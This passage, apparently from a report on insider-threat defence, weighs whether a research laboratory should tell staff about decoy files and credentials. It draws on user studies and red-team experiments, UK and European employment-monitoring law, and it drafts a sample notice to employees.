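The researchers caught all but four of the 173 participants breaking the rules in some way, according to *Honeytokens to detect, prevent, and remediate insider threats* (2016), a personal blog post by a reader of the full paper. The decoys caught practically everyone who cheated when a fifth of the loans were fake, but did noticeably worse when a tenth were. The earlier arithmetic for a stranger who opens 20 files explains much of this difference. A player who refers 20 loans at random has a 12 percent chance of missing every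 fake when a tenth are fake, and about a 1 percent chance when a fifth are.

The experiment has a few features that limit what a laboratory can infer from it:

- Both groups knew they could be caught, so the experiment compared a detailed warning with a vague one. It supports adding detail to an existing notice, but it does not show what happens when staff hear nothing.
- Avoiding a suspicious loan cost the player money, because the proper route paid half as much. A thief copying code gives up very little by skipping one odd file.
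- No research store could tolerate a fifth of its records being fake.

The bank's alert, like the alert on a false credential, went off only when someone used the decoy. Honest players could read every fake loan without setting it off, so announcing the decoys did not affect their work.

### Attackers who know about decoys

Sahin and colleagues at the software company SAP tested decoys on people who attacked a website after being told it contained them. In October 2019 they added a challenge to a month-long hacking competition for the company's employees. Players received a stolen login for an imitation hospital system and had to read a protected file. The instructions warned them that the site contained decoys and that getting caught would halve their points. When a player triggered a decoy, the system moved them, without telling them, to a copy of the site with a fake version of the file.

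Of the 98 people who tried, 51 percent set off at least one trap. Twenty-eight found a way in and answered a survey. Most of these said the warning had made them more careful, for example by avoiding automated tools, and 75 percent said they had avoided brute-force guessing. Nineteen of the 28 had ended up in the copy, but 89 percent of the 28 believed they had not.

The survey also covered which parts of the site players had suspected, and the researchers compared the answers with the logs.

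| Trap | Players who thought it was a decoy | Players who tampered with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie holding the username | 53% | 3% |
| Cookie holding the user's role | 61% | 14% |
| Hidden field in a form | 28% | 21% |
| Patient number in the web address | 7% | 61% |

The warned players mostly avoided what looked like bait but fell for the trap that looked like part of the site. Once staff have been told about decoys, a decoy must therefore look like an ordinary part of the system to work, which brings back the problem of honest researchers using it.

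To estimate the effect of the warning, Sahin and colleagues looked at the 76 people who had also tried another challenge, which had similar traps but no warning. Counting only the kinds of trap used in both challenges, 18 percent of them set one off after the warning and 37 percent did so without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0088), but the warning may not explain all of it, because the challenges differed in other ways. The researchers decided against warning only a random half of the players, partly because the players could talk to each other, as laboratory staff also could.

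One player reported using a colleague's link to the challenge to "try riskier stuff". An insider who knows about decoys might take similar risks on a colleague's unlocked computer, and the alert would point to an innocent person.

A larger experiment, the Tularosa Study, assigned its warnings at random. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 professional red teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their systems as a test. Each spent a day exploring a simulated network of 50 real machines. For about half of the participants, the researchers added 50 decoy machines that answered scans but could not be broken into. Some participants with decoys and some without also read a one-sentence warning, "There may be deception on the network."

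The table compares the two groups of 30 who faced decoys.

| Measure | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until the first decoy alert | 20.6 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Average number of decoy alerts per person | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| Average number of decoys chosen as targets in a common attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| People who tried to log in to a decoy, by hand or with an attack tool | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

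Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. Participants who were warned about the decoys seem to have searched for them, which wasted their time and set off more alerts. One wrote that every machine "seemed like it could be a honeypot".

The last row matters most for a laboratory watching its own staff. Nearly all the extra alerts came from touching and scanning machines, which intruders do to learn what a network contains but staff have little need to do. Attempting to log in is closer to trying a false password, and the warning halved the number of people who did it. A team that alerted only on use, to spare honest staff, would have caught 37 percent of the warned attackers instead of 73 percent.

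### Bluffing

A laboratory could deter some insiders by announcing decoys without planting any. In the Tularosa Study, 28 participants read a warning about decoys although their network contained none. Several blamed their failures on deception that wasn't there, but Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that the warning had no statistically significant effect on their behavior. They suspect this is because the simulated network had fewer faults than a real one, so there was less for an attacker to mistake for a trap.

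*WiP* proposes a related trick, giving real machines the known signs of a honeypot so that cautious attackers leave them alone. Among researchers this would be self-defeating, since honest colleagues would avoid real files too. The staff who run the systems might also discover the bluff, which would give them a reason to doubt the security team's other statements. Huang and Zhu's game suggests that misreporting the number of decoys can backfire even when the attacker is the only audience.

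### What UK organizations prefer

In December 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre published early findings from trials with 121 UK organizations and 14 suppliers in a post called *Cyber deception trials*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90 percent of the organizations preferred not to advertise that they used decoys. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* describes this as a practice rather than a preference, with only 10 percent announcing their decoys.

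The Centre thinks the majority may be missing an opportunity, because attackers who believe that decoys are present become less confident, which slows them down. Its finding shows which policy organizations prefer, but not which one catches more thieves. The finding also concerns public announcements, and the Centre has outside attackers in mind. An organization could tell its staff without telling the public, though a notice that 2,000 people have read will not stay private for long.

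### Why staff may react differently from outsiders

Of these studies, only the Ben-Gurion experiments put people in the role of an employee misusing an employer's data. Participants in SunDEW and Tularosa attacked systems they had never seen before, and those in SunDEW were masqueraders because they used a stolen login.

A vague warning that decoys are in use can make outsiders suspect everything, because they can't easily check what is real. A member of staff can ask a colleague whether a project is real, or wait a month to see whether anyone uses the file, so a warning should waste less of an insider's time than an outsider's.

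On the other hand, insiders have more to lose. The employer knows their name and address, and being caught could end their career. No experiment has reproduced those stakes, so the studies probably understate how much an announcement would deter staff. The effect may also fade over time. Tularosa participants read the warning on the day of the attack, while an employee may have read the notice three years before being tempted.

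How much deterrence would an announcement need to be worthwhile? Let h be the chance that hidden decoys detect a theft, a the lower chance after an announcement, and x the share of would-be thieves who give up because of it. For every would-be thief, hidden decoys leave 1 − h undetected thefts and announced ones leave (1 − x)(1 − a). Announcing leaves fewer when

x > (h − a) / (1 − a)

If hidden decoys catch 20 percent of thieves and announcing them halves that rate, as the SunDEW comparison suggests it might, the announcement must deter more than about 11 percent of would-be thieves to reduce undetected thefts. If hidden decoys catch only 4 percent, as they might among engineers taking their own team's work, the same halving lowers the threshold to about 2 percent. Detected thefts usually still do damage, which deterrence would prevent, so the real thresholds are usually lower.

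The calculation counts a thief who switches to a method that decoys can't detect as not deterred. Nobody has measured x for staff, but the thresholds are low enough that announcing the decoys looks like the better choice for a laboratory mainly worried about its own engineers. A laboratory that mainly fears stolen accounts has more reason to keep quiet, especially if intruders could read the notice on its internal website.

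### The law on covert monitoring

In many places the law limits this choice. The rules below cover monitoring in general and were not written with decoys in mind, so how they apply to decoys is partly open to argument, and a laboratory would need local legal advice.

The leading case at the European Court of Human Rights is *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*. In 2009, the manager of a Spanish supermarket that had been losing stock installed cameras. Staff knew about those at the entrances but not about others aimed at the tills. After ten days of hidden filming, the supermarket dismissed 14 people. Five of them complained that the filming had violated their right to private life, and a first panel of judges agreed in 2018. In October 2019 the court's Grand Chamber ruled by 14 votes to 3 that there had been no violation.

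The Grand Chamber held that employers should normally tell staff in advance that they will be filmed, and that only an overriding need to protect significant interests can justify covert filming. A slight suspicion of wrongdoing would not be enough. The supermarket reasonably suspected serious misconduct, had suffered large losses, and had signs that several employees were acting together. It also limited the filming to one area and a short period.

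This reasoning fits badly with undisclosed decoys that a laboratory leaves in place for months without suspecting anyone in particular, although a decoy collects far less information than a camera. Bait aimed at a specific suspect for a few weeks is closer to the supermarket's case.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. It expects employers to tell workers what they monitor and why, and accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as to detect suspected crime or gross misconduct. Before monitoring covertly, an employer should assess the risks to workers, get approval from senior management and set a time limit. A laboratory that announces its decoys but hides their locations can argue that its monitoring is not covert.

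**Germany.** Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives a works council, which employees elect to represent them, a right of co-determination over technical systems for monitoring employees' conduct or performance. Courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A company with a works council therefore can't secretly install decoys that log staff. It has to reach an agreement with the council, or go to a conciliation board if they disagree. The agreement could cover the kinds of decoy, the follow-up to an alert and the deletion of records, without listing the decoys' locations.

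Germany's Federal Labour Court has also limited secret monitoring of individuals. In 2017 it refused to let an employer use evidence from a hidden program that recorded a developer's keystrokes, because the employer had no concrete suspicion when it installed the program. A decoy records much less, but a laboratory that dismissed someone based on evidence from a secret decoy could face the same objection.

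**United States.** No general federal law requires private employers to announce monitoring, but some states have their own rules. Since May 2022, New York has required employers who monitor phone calls, email or internet use to give new staff written notice, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice at work. Delaware and Connecticut also require notice, though Connecticut makes an exception where an employer has reasonable grounds to think that an employee is breaking the law and that monitoring may produce evidence. Since January 2023, California's consumer privacy law has fully covered the staff of larger businesses, which must tell them what kinds of personal information they collect and why.

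These laws require much less detail than a list of decoys, and a general monitoring notice may satisfy them. However, a notice about office systems might not cover beacons, because a beacon that reports from a stolen file may record the network address of someone's home.

### A workable notice

The evidence and the law both favour telling staff that decoys exist while keeping the locations secret. A notice could read:

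> We monitor access to our research files, code and passwords to protect them from theft. As part of this, we place a small number of decoys that nobody needs for their work. We record which account opens or uses a decoy, and when. A decoy file may also report the network address of a computer outside the company that opens it. Opening a decoy is not misconduct, and we will not discipline anyone for that alone. An analyst first checks whether software or ordinary work explains it. Someone outside your management chain reviews the case before we give your name to a manager, and you can see the record and respond to it. If we find an innocent explanation, we delete the record within 30 days. We do not use safety concerns or reports of misconduct as bait. We ask you to have the data security contact confirm that a file you don't recognize is genuine before you base work on it. We also ask you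 not to look for decoys or share their locations.

Most of the notice covers what happens after an alert, because that is what honest staff have reason to fear. It makes only one promise about where decoys are not placed, and that promise protects whistleblowers. The notice makes no others because a thief could use them to learn where it is safe to look. A thief could also use the offer to confirm that a file is genuine, but would have to name the file, and the contact would keep a record.

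A laboratory would struggle to measure whether the notice works. If honest staff touched decoys nine times a year on average before the notice and five times in the year after, the drop could easily be chance. Even if the notice had no effect, about one year in nine would have five or fewer touches. The laboratory would probably learn more by interviewing staff before and after the notice, at least about trust.

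### Who must know the locations

*Perry* (2025) presents a framework for testing decoys against simulated attackers. On a network modelled on that of the credit agency Equifax, several layers of decoys delayed an ordinary attacker by 49 percent, but delayed an attacker who already knew the network's layout by an average of 2.5 percent. A member of staff with a list of decoy locations would have a similar advantage, so the list should be short and few people should be able to read it.

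Two people on the security team need the full list of decoys so that they can check each other's changes. One storage engineer needs to know only about decoys in the systems they maintain. The analysts who handle alerts can look up an individual decoy when it is triggered, and the data security contact can look up an individual file when a researcher asks about it. The outside reviewer needs only the details of a case. Senior managers, the works council and the legal department should approve the policy without seeing any decoy locations.

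FinTech Futures' *Stopping malicious insiders with deception technology* advises bringing these groups together before planting any decoys, because poor understanding of the plan often causes the most friction. The people who run backups and search tools belong in that meeting, since they can explain which programs will read the decoys.

The list of decoys is worth protecting with an alert. Only a handful of people have a reason to open it, which is less true of any file in the shared store, and a thief who knows that decoys exist will want it. When someone who has seen the list changes jobs or leaves, the team should replace the decoys that person knew about.
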